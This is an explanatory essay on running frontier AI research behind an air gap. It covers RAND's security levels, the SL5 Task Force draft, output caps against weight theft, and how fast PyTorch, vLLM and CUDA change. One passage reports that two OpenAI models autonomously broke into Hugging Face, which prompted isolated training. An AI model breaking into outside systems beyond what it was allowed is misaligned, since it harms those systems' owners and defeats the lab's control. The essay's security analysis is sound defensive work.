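# Running AI research on an air-gapped network: open-source software, updates and vendor support

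## What an air-gapped AI lab is and whom it depends on

An air-gapped AI lab would keep its models and research on computers with no network connection to the outside world. Armed forces and intelligence agencies have worked this way for decades, and AI developers have begun to consider it because of theft. Everything a model has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and the weights are a file. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) puts such files in the range of terabytes and notes that anyone with unthrottled access could easily copy them. Disconnecting the computers removes the easiest way to get that file out, and proposals for resisting the most capable states (the Security Level 5, or SL5, standard) rely on isolation for their most sensitive parts.

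AI research depends on other people's software and hardware. A large training run uses open-source code that changes every few weeks, low-level programs that only the chip maker can repair, and help from the chip maker's engineers when thousands of chips malfunction at once. An isolated lab needs all of this as much as any other lab does, but has to get it into a network designed to let nothing in or out.

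### Isolated, classified and restricted networks

*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007), a standard reference for the field's vocabulary, defines an air gap by two conditions: the two systems have no physical connection, and data moves between them only by hand, under human control. Its example is two computers on opposite sides of a room, with a person carrying a disk from one to the other. Data can therefore cross an air gap, but it crosses slowly, and someone is answerable for each transfer.

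A classified network is one that a government has approved to hold secret information up to a stated level. According to the German broadcaster DW, the United States has three main levels: confidential, secret and top secret. The Pentagon runs a separate network for secret material, SIPRNet, and another for top secret intelligence, JWICS. To their users, these networks look much like any office network. *Secret IP*, an official description of the secret-level service archived in 2016, lists e-mail, web services and file transfer among its uses. A classified network can also extend beyond one building. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear stockpile, opened a classified cloud with Amazon Web Services in June 2026, and NNSA (2026) expects it to connect distant laboratories, plants and other sites.

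"Air-gapped" therefore describes how a network is wired, while "classified" describes permission. Classified networks are usually air-gapped, since nobody may connect them to the internet, but some exchange data with less secret networks through a cross-domain solution, an approved device that filters whatever passes. By Shirey's definition, a network connected through an automatic filter of that kind is not air-gapped. Nearly all public evidence about isolated computing comes from classified networks, some of which are a little less isolated than a strictly air-gapped lab would be.

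The isolated network is the classified side of such an arrangement, and the ordinary network that supplies its software is the unclassified side. Engineers often call them the "high side" and "low side". Both pairs of names also fit a private company's isolated network, even if it holds no government secrets. People who work on both sides need access to two sets of machines, and they tire of it. The Defense Department reports that some JWICS users have made it their "daily system" rather than switch between it and SIPRNet. An AI researcher would find it harder to settle on one side, because the documentation and new papers are on one network and the models are on the other.

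A restricted network is weaker than an air gap because it stays connected to the outside, and software controls what may use the connection. Vendors sometimes sell this as an air gap. IBM's *What is an air gap?* distinguishes physical air gaps from "logical" and "cloud" ones, which are easier to keep up to date but less robust. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reports OpenAI's October 2026 announcement that its frontier models would lose internet access during training. This measure limited what the models could reach but did not isolate the lab.

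Restrictions on an AI system can slow its users even when the network is not isolated, and the two effects are easy to confuse. One US official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that 20 minutes with a commercial model at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. The official was talking about GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform for unclassified work, and complained that it had no way to build agents or connect the model to an inbox. Operators can enable or withhold these features whether or not the network is isolated.

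### The software stack

A researcher who wants to change how a model uses the earlier words in a text might write twenty lines in the lab's training code. The framework, the library for building and training models, turns those lines into operations on large arrays of numbers and calculates how to adjust each of the model's weights. A compiler then translates the operations into kernels, small programs that each do one job on the chip, or the framework picks a kernel that the chip maker has already tuned. No single chip can hold a frontier model, so a communication library passes partial results among thousands of chips. The driver sends work from the operating system to the chip. Firmware, the software that runs inside the chip and the parts around it, manages power, memory and errors while the chip does the arithmetic.

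All these layers together make up the software stack, and few of them come from the lab.

| Layer | Usual supplier | Is the source open? |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | The lab itself | No, the lab keeps it secret |
| Framework | PyTorch (begun at Meta, now under a foundation) or JAX (Google) | Yes |
| Compiler and kernels | OpenAI's Triton, Google's XLA, NVIDIA's CUDA tools and libraries | Triton and XLA yes, NVIDIA's compiler and main libraries mostly no |
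| Communication library | NVIDIA (NCCL) or AMD (RCCL) | Yes |
| Driver | The chip maker | In part: NVIDIA publishes the portion that runs inside the Linux kernel and keeps the rest closed, while AMD publishes most of its own |
| Firmware | Makers of chips, network cards and servers | Almost never |
| Chip | NVIDIA, AMD or Google as designer, mostly TSMC as manufacturer | No |

Below the lab's own code, the stack tends to become more closed at lower layers. An isolated lab can read PyTorch, repair it and build its own copy without outside help. It can't do the same with the firmware of an NVIDIA chip, because the chip loads only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. A lab with excellent programmers and no outside contact could maintain the upper layers for a long time but would still be unable to fix problems in the lowest ones.

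The open layers make a lab depend on outsiders in another way. Each has an upstream, the public project from which the lab takes its copy, where volunteers, chip makers and rival labs write changes every day. Each also has dependencies, which are other software it needs to run. Installing PyTorch on an ordinary Linux machine with NVIDIA chips typically brings in about two dozen other packages, many of them NVIDIA's own. Most researchers never look at that list because the packages download automatically.

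### What happens when the connection goes

In an ordinary week, an internet-connected lab receives new versions of its software, fixes for security holes, and help from its vendors' engineers.

Researchers normally install a new version of a package with one command, which contacts a public server and downloads the package with all its dependencies. On an isolated network, the command can't reach that server. Somebody on the unclassified side has to collect the package and its dependencies in versions that work together, check the files, and copy them to a removable medium, such as the USB drive that TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* gives as an example. Somebody then carries the medium across and installs the contents. If a dependency is missing, somebody has to make another trip. A lab can make this easier by keeping a mirror on the classified side, which is a local copy of a public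 repository that staff refresh at intervals. Researchers can then use the same command as before, but the software is only as recent as the last refresh. The lag is the time between a version's public release and its use on the isolated network.

Security fixes travel by the same route, but waiting for them leaves the lab exposed to known security holes. A project that publishes a fix also shows attackers where the hole was, so connected labs hurry to install it. An isolated lab leaves the hole open for longer, though fewer people can reach it, because an attacker would need an insider or a doctored file among the lab's imports. The isolated lab is plainly safer against an attacker who works only over the internet, but an old, unpatched cluster is easier to exploit for one who has already planted something inside. For the closed layers, the vendor's delay adds to the lab's own, since the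 vendor has to write the fix before the lab can begin to import it.

Vendor support is the hardest kind of help to replace, because it requires information to leave the lab. Large clusters fail in ways that no manual describes. A connected lab can send the vendor its logs and perhaps a crash dump, a file that records the contents of memory when a program or machine fails, or let the vendor's engineer log in remotely. The air gap rules out remote login, and sending a crash dump is risky because it may contain pieces of the weights or training code that the gap exists to protect. Either a person reviews the file before it goes out, or the vendor sends a cleared engineer, an employee with the security clearance to work on the classified side. Shirey notes that moving data between networks of different security levels may involve an "upgrade or downgrade operation", a formal change in how secret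 the data is. Importing software carries a risk of sabotage, while sending out a crash dump requires the lab to decide that the contents are no longer secret, and it cannot undo a mistake.

### Running a finished model and training a new one

AI models already run on classified networks, and more are being added. In May 2026 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the War Department, announced that it would bring in technology from eight companies. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's cloud category for data up to secret, and Impact Level 7, for more sensitive material. OpenAI's reasoning models had already been running for months on Venado, a classified supercomputer at Los Alamos (NNSA, 2025).

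None of this requires training the model on the classified side. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes the usual method, retrieval-augmented generation. When an intelligence analyst types a question, the system searches documents the analyst is cleared to see and sends the relevant passages to a commercial model running on secure servers. The model uses them to write an answer, and many such systems then erase the exchange. The model's weights don't change. Agencies also prefer this method because a model trained on every secret might reveal any of them to a user who isn't authorized to know it.

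A finished model is also fairly easy to replace. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk early in 2026, after a dispute over how the military might use its models. By September, according to Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, about 90 percent of the work on classified systems had moved to other companies' models, and the rest was due to move by the end of that month. Michael also said that the leading model changes "every month", perhaps every week. A migration that takes most of a year is slow compared with that pace, but signing new contracts and adapting other vendors' systems can take up much of the time, so the migration's length is a poor guide to technical lag.

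Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. Some of them fail every day, and researchers keep changing the code while they plan the next run. A lab doing this work would constantly use all its outside supplies, while an agency serving a finished model might run the same software for months.

Adapting an existing model falls somewhere between the two, and efforts to do this with classified data have begun. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* describes a plan for an accredited data centre to combine a copy of a company's model with secret material. The Pentagon planned to test this first on unclassified data such as commercial satellite images, and the companies' staff would see the secret data only in rare cases and with clearance. Mitchell's (2026) *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for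 agencies* reports that in June 2026 Palantir began offering US agencies a way to train NVIDIA's open Nemotron models on their own data in air-gapped environments. In both cases somebody else has already done the expensive work of building the model. The agency adjusts it, which takes a small fraction of the chips and much less new code than building one from scratch.

No public record shows anyone training a frontier model from scratch on a classified network. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes the best documents available, more than 400 pages of military contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The contracts cover prototypes of military tools, which became the basis for the AI now on the classified networks. Each contract is worth at most $200 million, while a frontier training cluster costs billions. Venado has 2,560 of NVIDIA's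 Grace Hopper chips, while the largest commercial clusters have more than 100,000 chips. Many of the contract pages are heavily redacted, and a secret programme might not appear in them at all. But training a frontier model would require so many chips and so much electricity that suppliers and neighbours would probably notice.

Nobody can simply look up how an isolated frontier lab performs. The open questions are how many days or months it would lag behind, how exposed it would be to known security holes awaiting fixes and to faults that only an absent vendor understands, how much it would spend on extra staff and duplicate machines, and how many experiments its researchers would never get to run. The evidence has to come from US classified networks, the supercomputers of the nuclear weapons laboratories, and Chinese labs working under export controls, which each face some of the same constraints.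 Each also has burdens that have little to do with being disconnected, such as approval rules written for other purposes, and a new lab might be able to avoid some of those.

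## Deciding what goes behind the gap

A lab first has to decide which of its computers to disconnect. Somebody has to carry software across the gap for every disconnected machine, review it and keep it up to date, so this decision largely determines how much work there is. A lab can put its whole research organisation behind the gap or only the systems that hold model weights. It can also stay connected and strictly limit how much data may leave.

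### RAND's five security levels

The terms of this debate come from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research institute RAND based on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The report defines five security levels by the attackers that a system can probably stop. Security Level 1 (SL1) covers amateurs, SL2 covers professional hackers looking for easy targets, and SL3 covers criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. SL4 covers the routine operations of leading state hackers, and SL5 covers the few operations that the most capable states give top priority.

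RAND listed the measures it considered the minimum for each security level, and each level includes all the measures from the levels below it. In 2024, RAND concluded that no lab could yet reach SL5 and that nobody could protect an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers.

The leading labs are still well short of that level. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a December 2026 *Financial Times* report in which two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made its assessments without access to the company's internal systems. But in its own risk report in August, Anthropic had described state attackers with novel methods as "out of scope" for its current safeguards.

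### Three places to draw the boundary

Staying connected disrupts research least. In one SL3 arrangement that RAND describes, approved researchers can run any code on a server that holds the weights. They upload code and data through one interface and receive results through another, which might return no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. At SL4 the lab enforces the output limit in hardware, for instance with a low-capacity cable. RAND's example limit is 5 percent of the weights' size per year, so an intruder who controlled everything inside would need 20 years to copy out the whole model. But a compressed copy or a part of the model may be good enough to use, so RAND advises assuming that the useful portion is at least ten times smaller than the file, which cuts the 20 years to two at most.

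An output limit doesn't slow software coming in. Researchers could download a new version of PyTorch in the morning and upload it to the protected server in the afternoon. At SL4, though, RAND also wants a thorough security review of applications before they run on sensitive machines, and it doubts that popular machine-learning platforms would pass, because they have so many dependencies. A lab would have to put great effort into securing them or write its own. Connected labs defending against states would face the same work, so the air gap isn't the cause of it.

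For SL5, RAND proposed isolating the weights completely. Training, and any research that needs direct access to the weights, would move to a network with no outside connection. Several people would have to approve anything that left, and the total would stay under 50 gigabytes a month. This limit is looser than the SL4 example for models smaller than 12 terabytes. For a one-terabyte model, the SL4 example allows 50 gigabytes a year. The added protection at SL5 comes from having no outside connection and from the human review. RAND also suggested a sealed device that would store the weights and run the model but could never output the weights, much like the hardware modules that protect encryption keys. RAND knew of no such device.

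If a lab isolates only the weights, the training software stack has to cross the gap, while researchers' editors, documentation and small experiments stay on the connected side, along with their ideas. Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, that a valuable training method can fit in a couple of lines of code. A separate RAND report counts such algorithmic insights among the most valuable assets in AI, so a thief might not need the weights. Isolating the whole lab protects the ideas as well, but then the lab has to import every tool its researchers use, including plotting libraries.

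| Boundary | What sits behind it | Software to carry across | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected lab with output limits | Servers holding weights, on a capped link | None by hand, though high security levels still require review | Research ideas, and the weights at a slow rate |
| Weights only | Training, running the model, research on its weights | The stack from firmware to framework | Research ideas and unfinished training code |
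| Whole lab | All of that, plus researchers' own machines and experiments | Everything researchers use | Whatever insiders or doctored imports can reach |

### The SL5 Task Force's draft standard

The most detailed published plan, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), isolates the whole lab and then isolates the weights again inside it. It is a preliminary draft, version 0.1, released in March 2026 for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that brings together security engineers from frontier labs, government specialists and data-centre operators. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It adds to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. Existing standards need such additions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* lists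 gaps in them, including the lack of a definition of weights, training runs and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) as critical data.

The outer network, called the SL5 Network, has no external connections. It can span several sites, including offices in a city such as San Francisco, over links that each pass through two encryption devices from different makers.

This network contains the weight enclaves, smaller networks that hold the models a lab has decided to protect at this level. Everything that needs direct access to the models' weights happens there: training, fine-tuning, running the model, and mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Each enclave sits in a single facility and has no direct network link to any other, so staff have to carry large transfers on encrypted media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make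 training one model across several sites infeasible.

Only approved code runs in an enclave. The lab tests each program and then signs it, which means attaching a cryptographic mark that machines check before running the program. The AI chips check the signature on every piece of code they execute, including individual kernels, and they accept firmware only if the manufacturer has signed it. Nobody may write and run code interactively inside an enclave, so researchers cannot use the notebooks in which they usually try things out on a model. To test twenty changed lines on the frontier model, a researcher has to write them elsewhere, have the code tested and signed, and then deploy it.

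The rules are looser outside the enclaves, where AI models can write and run research experiments in confined environments with few privileges, without full human review of the code.

Hardware also limits the data leaving each enclave, so that copying out a model would take unacceptably long. The draft gives no figure for this limit but suggests ways to stay under it. A lab could send a model's answer without its reasoning, combine results, or have the frontier model send out only a high-level plan for weaker models to carry out.

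Thiergart and colleagues say much less about importing software. All data from outside, including code and configuration files, has to wait in a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. Automated tools screen it, and people review some or all of what the tools flag. The draft concedes that the best available tools can't reliably catch what a sophisticated attacker has planted. The lab also keeps a list of the programs that may run in the enclaves and decides for itself how often to revise it.

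Most of the acquisition and supply-chain controls concern hardware. Labs should write security features into their contracts for AI chips before the maker finalises the design. The testing control covers counterfeit parts, configuration settings and physical inspection. One of NIST's original controls calls for an assessment before any update, but the Task Force's guidance on it covers only testing a sample of new chips. Labs also have to keep an inventory of suppliers, which suits companies with contracts better than volunteers who maintain an open-source package. A lab should develop its own versions of critical components from suppliers it can't trust and keep the source code, build scripts and tests needed to maintain them, though it can't do this for chip firmware.

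The draft sets no deadline for security fixes and no procedure for updating a program the lab has already approved. It keeps NIST's requirement that malware scanners update automatically, but doesn't explain how updates would reach an air-gapped network. Version 0.1 is intentionally limited to measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. The Task Force intends to base the full standard on the Pentagon's Impact Level 6 rules for secret data.

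RAND's lists suggest that the missing part will be hard to write. SL5 keeps SL3's rule that production systems install critical updates within seven days, and SL4's thorough review of applications. It adds that all software should come from the lab itself or an extremely reliable source. A lab would have to satisfy all three across an air gap.

### Switching within six months

The Task Force does not expect labs to work this way yet, but it wants them to have the option by 2028 or 2029 and to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the project's page, gives three to six months.

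Six months may be enough to move into an existing secure building, but it is very unlikely to be enough to rebuild the software. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimates that leading labs have up to billions of lines of code. It proposes that US agencies develop ways to audit this code and replace insecure dependencies with verified ones. RAND warned that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and interpretability research, fail even its SL3 rules because they give users full access to the weights.

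Before the decision, the lab would need its own copy of every package, a way to build the whole stack without internet access, tests good enough to base signing decisions on, and debugging tools that work under the new restrictions. The stack changes every few weeks, so a copy prepared a year ahead would be out of date on the day of the switch. The lab would therefore have to run the import process continually while it was still connected. An engineer who found a dependency missing during this rehearsal could still download it.

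IFP argues that creating this option does not in itself slow AI progress. That is plausible for tools that the government pays others to develop, but less convincing inside a lab, where the people best able to rebuild the training stack are the ones who keep it running now. IFP also wants to start with small pilot facilities that would run finished models but not pretrain new ones. These would test the buildings and guards well but leave most of the training software untested.

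### Would any lab adopt it?

One objection is that no lab would accept isolation on this scale, because it would slow research so much that the lab fell behind its rivals. Managers would instead settle for something weaker and call it equivalent. There is a good deal to support this. IFP notes that a company investing heavily in security on its own puts itself at a disadvantage. RAND's experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that they expected to hurt productivity and collaboration. A weak substitute would also be easy to pass off as equivalent, since the draft standard lets a lab's own security chief certify its facilities. Thiergart and colleagues list the value of such self-certification as an open question.

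Thiergart, who co-leads the Task Force, accepts much of the diagnosis. In the 2025 talk she called the productivity costs of government-style compartmentalisation "prohibitive" and doubted that frontier engineers would move to the desert to work beside a data centre. She proposed adapting government methods where possible and radically simplifying the training stack. The draft standard follows this approach by allowing city offices and letting unreviewed experiments run outside the enclaves. OpenAI's security chief and a deputy security chief at Anthropic contributed to the draft, though according to the acknowledgements, contributing does not imply endorsement.

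Labs have also begun to accept some isolation. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had autonomously broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Security experts quoted by Alspach (2026), in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*, thought that air-gapped testing might become essential. OpenAI cut off internet access during training that October and, according to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, applies the same approach to evaluation. The models now work with a stored copy of the web, according to Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. A leading lab therefore accepted a restriction on its most valuable work within about three months of the incident. But the restriction applied to the models, so it is weak evidence about what researchers would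 accept for their own tools.

The cap on outgoing data is easier to test because the arithmetic is simple. Some of RAND's experts thought output limits would barely affect legitimate work, while others expected severe harm. Both could be right, depending on who uses the output. If the cap were 5 percent of the model's size per year, as in RAND's example, a one-terabyte model could send out about 1.6 kilobytes a second, or roughly 400 tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word). That is about as much as seventy people could read without pausing. But an AI agent writes perhaps 50 to 100 tokens a second, so the link would serve only four to eight agents at a time.

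That matters because the Task Force's primary use case is a lab close to fully automating its research, which might want thousands of agents. A larger model, compression and stripped-out reasoning would each raise the number severalfold, possibly into the hundreds or beyond. The lab could also move the agents' experiments into the enclave, where the cap doesn't apply, but then every program they write needs testing and a signature. Good design can reduce this burden a lot, but nobody can say how far until someone sets the cap, which the draft leaves open.

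The enclave design does less to reduce delays caused by the outer air gap. Moving an experiment out of an enclave spares the researcher the wait for a signature, but the experiment still runs on an isolated network. A researcher who needs this week's version of a library must wait for someone to import it, even if the experiment doesn't use the weights. Isolating only the weights would remove that wait for much of the lab's work, but it would leave the lab's ideas on a connected network. If the lab wants to protect both the weights and the ideas, the delay depends on how many packages its researchers use and how often they need new versions.

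## Listing the software and how fast it changes

Before a lab disconnects anything, it can find out how many packages its researchers use and how often those packages change. It needs an inventory to do this.

### Taking the inventory

Direct dependencies, the packages that the lab's own code names, are the easiest to list. Each has dependencies of its own. A tool called a resolver can work out the full set and write a lock file, which records one exact version of every package.

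Luu's *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* describes how the maintainers of vLLM, the most widely used open-source engine for running language models, learned to lock the version of every dependency. Labs need such an engine for training too, because in reinforcement learning a model has to attempt tasks so that its attempts can be scored. vLLM's maintainers used to leave the versions of some dependencies open. A test would pass on Monday and crash on Wednesday with no relevant change to vLLM. Hours later, somebody would discover that FlashInfer, a library of kernels, had released a new version in between. These failures stopped recurring once the maintainers locked all the versions.

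Software on an isolated network can't change overnight in this way. But an isolated lab still needs lock files, because two engineers who download the same package a week apart on the unclassified side can get different dependencies.

A Python lock file leaves out the build tools. A lab that compiles its own copies also needs compilers, NVIDIA's CUDA toolkit and other projects' source code. The build instructions in PyTorch's *Notice* (2026) start with a recursive copy of the repository, which also fetches the projects nested inside it. A finished container may leave out build tools too. vLLM's maintainers build theirs in stages, with the compilers in an early stage and the finished program in a later one, so a list of the final image's contents may not be enough to rebuild it.

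A container includes its own libraries but uses the driver and firmware of the machine it runs on, so the lab has to record driver and firmware versions for each machine.

Services that programs contact in the background are the hardest to find. If a user gives vLLM the name of a public model, it downloads the weights from Hugging Face. OpenAI's tiktoken library, which splits text into tokens, downloads its vocabulary file on first use. vLLM has also long sent usage statistics to its developers by default. None of these connections appears in a lock file. The practical way to find them is to run the lab's real jobs on a connected machine, record every outgoing connection, and then run the jobs again with the network cable unplugged. Even then, a job that needs a certain file only occasionally may pass the test and fail months later.

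A single update can involve many components. The release notes for vLLM 0.20.0, which came out in May 2026, list fifteen that the project changed, added, moved or dropped. They include PyTorch, CUDA, Python and Transformers, Hugging Face's library of model definitions. Of the other eleven, five are kernel libraries or tools for writing kernels, one moves data between machines, one loads weights, and four handle sound and video. A lab with only NVIDIA chips could leave out AITER, which is for AMD chips. But the maintainers moved two of the sound and video libraries into the common requirements, so even a lab that works only with text would have to import them or edit the requirements list.

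### Release rates in 2026

PyTorch had four major releases in 2025. In March 2026, PyTorch (2026) announced that it was moving from quarterly releases to one every two months. The counts of commits (recorded changes to the code) below come from the release announcements.

| PyTorch version | Released in 2026 | Commits | Contributors | Ready-made CUDA builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.11 | 23 March | 2,723 | 432 | 13.0 becomes the default, with 12.6 and 12.8 still available |
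| 2.12 | 13 May | 2,926 | 457 | 12.8 dropped, 13.2 added as an experiment |
| 2.13 | July | 3,328 | 526 | 12.6 still available |
| 2.14 | 2 September | 2,995 | 487 | Last release with any CUDA 12 build |
| 2.15 | 28 October | 3,117 | 583 | 13.2 becomes the default, 13.4 added |

PyTorch released version 2.10 in January, and Simpson (2026), in *Building the Open Intelligence Layer*, expects 2.16 before the end of December, which would make seven releases in the year.

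PyTorch's release frequency has risen more than the rate of change in its code. In 2024 PyTorch counted 4,095 commits in version 2.5, which covered about three months, or roughly 1,400 a month. Version 2.15 averages about 1,700 a month. The maintainers are mostly splitting a somewhat larger number of changes into smaller releases. An isolated lab that took every second release would get one every four months, not much less often than PyTorch released new versions until 2025.

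vLLM changes faster. Luu counts 1,918 commits in June 2026, or 64 a day, and the project has aimed for a release every two weeks since November 2025. vLLM's *Release v0.28.0* contained 584 commits in August, and vLLM's *v0.29.0* had 594 in September. Its dependencies had changed too. Between 0.20.0 and 0.29.0, FlashInfer went from version 0.6.8 to 0.6.18, and NIXL, the library that moves data between machines, went from 0.10.1 to 1.3.2. By early December vLLM was still on its two-week schedule and approaching version 0.34.

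The chip makers' layers also change several times a year. PyTorch's default CUDA version moved from 13.0 to 13.2 between March and October, and by September vLLM offered optional builds for 13.4 and 13.5. PyTorch's builds for ROCm, AMD's counterpart to CUDA, went from version 7.14 in September to 10.0 in October. NCCL, NVIDIA's communication library, matters to a lab mainly because other software requires minimum versions of it. For example, PyTorch 2.15 needs NCCL 2.29 or later to use a quicker way of regrouping the surviving chips after a failure. Google has released JAX about once a month in recent years.

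NVIDIA also packages PyTorch with its own libraries in a monthly container, after testing and tuning them together. NVIDIA's *PyTorch Release Notes* list 108 of these containers from April 2017 to July 2026, with only four months missed. The container is convenient for an isolated lab to import because NVIDIA has already found versions that work together, but it doesn't include other software the researchers have installed.

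### From one new model down to the driver

Packages depend on particular versions of one another, so a lab often can't update just one. Suppose in May 2026 a lab was running PyTorch 2.10 on machines with drivers from the CUDA 12 period, and a researcher wanted to compare the lab's model with DeepSeek V4, a new open-weight model from a Chinese company. vLLM added initial support for DeepSeek V4 in version 0.20.0.

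That version came with PyTorch 2.11, which vLLM's maintainers listed as a breaking change. It also moved to version 5 of Transformers, so the lab would have to check any of its own scripts written for version 4. Its standard build used CUDA 13.0. PyTorch's *torch 2.11.0* warned that an ordinary installation might fail on machines with only CUDA 12 drivers, and PyTorch (2026) gives the driver required on Linux as 580.65.06. Because all jobs on a machine share one driver, running one new model on a machine with an older driver would require the lab to interrupt other people's work, replace the driver and test their jobs again.

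Labs with older drivers could use the build that vLLM's maintainers also published for CUDA 12.9 or, on data-centre chips, NVIDIA's compatibility package, which lets newer CUDA versions run on some older drivers. But that same month, PyTorch 2.12 dropped its CUDA 12.8 build because, according to PyTorch's *Introducing CUDA 13.2 and Deprecating CUDA 12.8 (Release 2.12)*, it added maintenance work without a clear benefit. The remaining CUDA 12.6 build didn't support NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, so a lab with a Blackwell cluster had to move to CUDA 13 if it wanted a ready-made copy of PyTorch 2.12. Labs with the previous generation, Hopper, could keep using the CUDA 12.6 build through version 2.14, but from 2.15 they would have to compile PyTorch themselves to stay on CUDA 12.6.

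The lab could therefore put off the driver upgrade for months, though not indefinitely. Old builds stay available for download, and vLLM still published CUDA 12.9 images in September. But to stay on CUDA 12 and keep getting new versions of everything that depends on it, the lab would have to do the compiling itself.

Waiting a little would also have helped in this case. Luu reports that 0.20.0 needed two emergency patches within days. One problem broke OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models on Blackwell when a user split them across several chips. The other sharply slowed DeepSeek V4 on NVIDIA's GB200 systems. A lab that rushed the release across the air gap to run DeepSeek V4 on those machines would have imported the slow version and then needed to import the fix. vLLM's maintainers have since added nightly speed and accuracy tests, which should make first releases safer, but waiting two weeks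 still lets an isolated lab learn of problems that other users report before it imports a release.

Version requirements in chains like this one are also becoming looser. Compiled packages usually have to match the exact PyTorch version they were built for, but PyTorch's developers now offer a stable binary interface, a fixed set of conventions that lets compiled programs call PyTorch across versions. TorchVision, PyTorch's image library, adopted it in September, so a lab can upgrade PyTorch without upgrading TorchVision. vLLM's maintainers finished the first stage of the same change in November. These changes remove some forced upgrades near the top of the stack, but they don't affect the version requirements between CUDA and the driver.

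### How much of this a frontier lab needs

A lab that trains its own models on one maker's chips can ignore many updates, but fewer of PyTorch's than one might expect. PyTorch (2026) lists six headline changes in version 2.15. Three improve training across many chips, and one speeds up text generation on Blackwell. Only the Apple item is clearly irrelevant to a lab with NVIDIA chips. The last item mostly covers AMD and Intel hardware, but it also includes newer versions of CUDA and Python.

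An isolated lab has more reason than a connected one to import some of the training changes, because it can't let a vendor's engineer log in. In PyTorch 2.15, when chips stop responding to one another, a recorder writes to disk what each was doing at that moment. Previously, engineers often had to reproduce such a failure by hand to find its cause. Version 2.14 had already added a way to rebuild the group of communicating chips in place after a failure instead of restarting it (PyTorch, 2026).

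A lab needs software that supports new chips by the day they arrive. PyTorch 2.14 added support for Rubin, NVIDIA's generation after Blackwell. Simpson reports that vLLM on a Rubin rack reached 58 times the throughput of the previous generation when each user received 387 tokens a second. The gap is presumably this wide because the older machines can serve very few users at that speed, and it would be smaller at ordinary speeds. Even so, a lab whose software was too old to use new chips properly would waste far more money than it saved on imports.

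Speed-ups on existing hardware vary enormously:

| Update | Reported effect | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| New attention kernels, PyTorch 2.11 | 1.2 to 3.2 times faster | FlexAttention on Hopper and Blackwell, when arithmetic is the bottleneck |
| Eigendecomposition, PyTorch 2.12 | Up to 100 times faster | Batches of matrices, mostly in scientific computing |
| Attention setting, PyTorch 2.12 | 5 to 26 percent faster | AMD's MI350X |
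| Automatic choice of matrix kernels, PyTorch 2.14 | Roughly flat on average, from 0.66 to 1.57 times the old speed | Individual matrix shapes on NVIDIA's H100 |
| Saved intermediate states, vLLM 0.29.0 | 9 to 25 percent improvement in time to the first token | Models with Mamba layers, an alternative to attention |
| Three weeks of tuning in vLLM | 5.3 times the throughput | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 150 tokens a second per user |

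Attention kernels are the clearest case of an update that a training lab would want soon. Attention is the operation that relates each word to the earlier ones, and nearly every language model uses it. If attention took a fifth of each training step, doubling its speed would shorten the step by a tenth. On a cluster that costs billions, that saving justifies a special transfer across the air gap, unless the lab has already written kernels that are as good.

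A lab can sometimes get the benefit of a software change without importing the updated software. For the AMD setting, the author changed one number in the code, from 1 to 2. An engineer at an isolated lab could read about the change on the unclassified side, walk over and type it in. A lab can do this with a few small changes, but each one makes its copy harder to merge with later versions.

A frontier lab would find it hard to use the largest gain from tuning, 5.3 times, because vLLM's contributors achieved it on a model whose design was public. A lab with a secret model of a different design has to do most of that tuning itself, whether or not it has an internet connection. Support for new models fills a large part of vLLM's release notes, but it matters to such a lab only when it wants to run other people's models.

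The newest specialised code does not always improve speed by much. In September vLLM introduced a set of portable layers because its fastest code was becoming harder to run on older and unusual chips. According to PyTorchKR's *vLLM의 하드웨어에 구애받지 않는 모델* (2026), a Korean translation of a PyTorch blog post, the portable layers came within 3.4 percent of the specialised layers' throughput on the H100, averaged over three recent models. The H100 dates from 2022, though, and the gap could well be larger on a chip that programmers are still learning to use.

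The leading labs publish little about their own software stacks. OpenAI standardised on PyTorch in 2020. Google trains its Gemini models with JAX, and xAI said it trained Grok-1 on a custom stack based on JAX, Rust and Kubernetes. None of them publishes how far its internal copies differ from the public versions or how often it updates them. DeepSeek has its own engine, DeepInfer. Simpson reports that vLLM came within 6 percent of DeepInfer's speed at generating text for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on a rack of NVIDIA's GB300 chips. So a lab can build an engine that doesn't depend on vLLM's fortnightly releases, but public developers can nearly match its speed within weeks of getting the model.

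A frontier lab could probably get by with a PyTorch release every four months, an occasional new version of vLLM, and larger upgrades timed to new chips. I expect it would make exceptions to get a fast new kernel or fix a serious bug.

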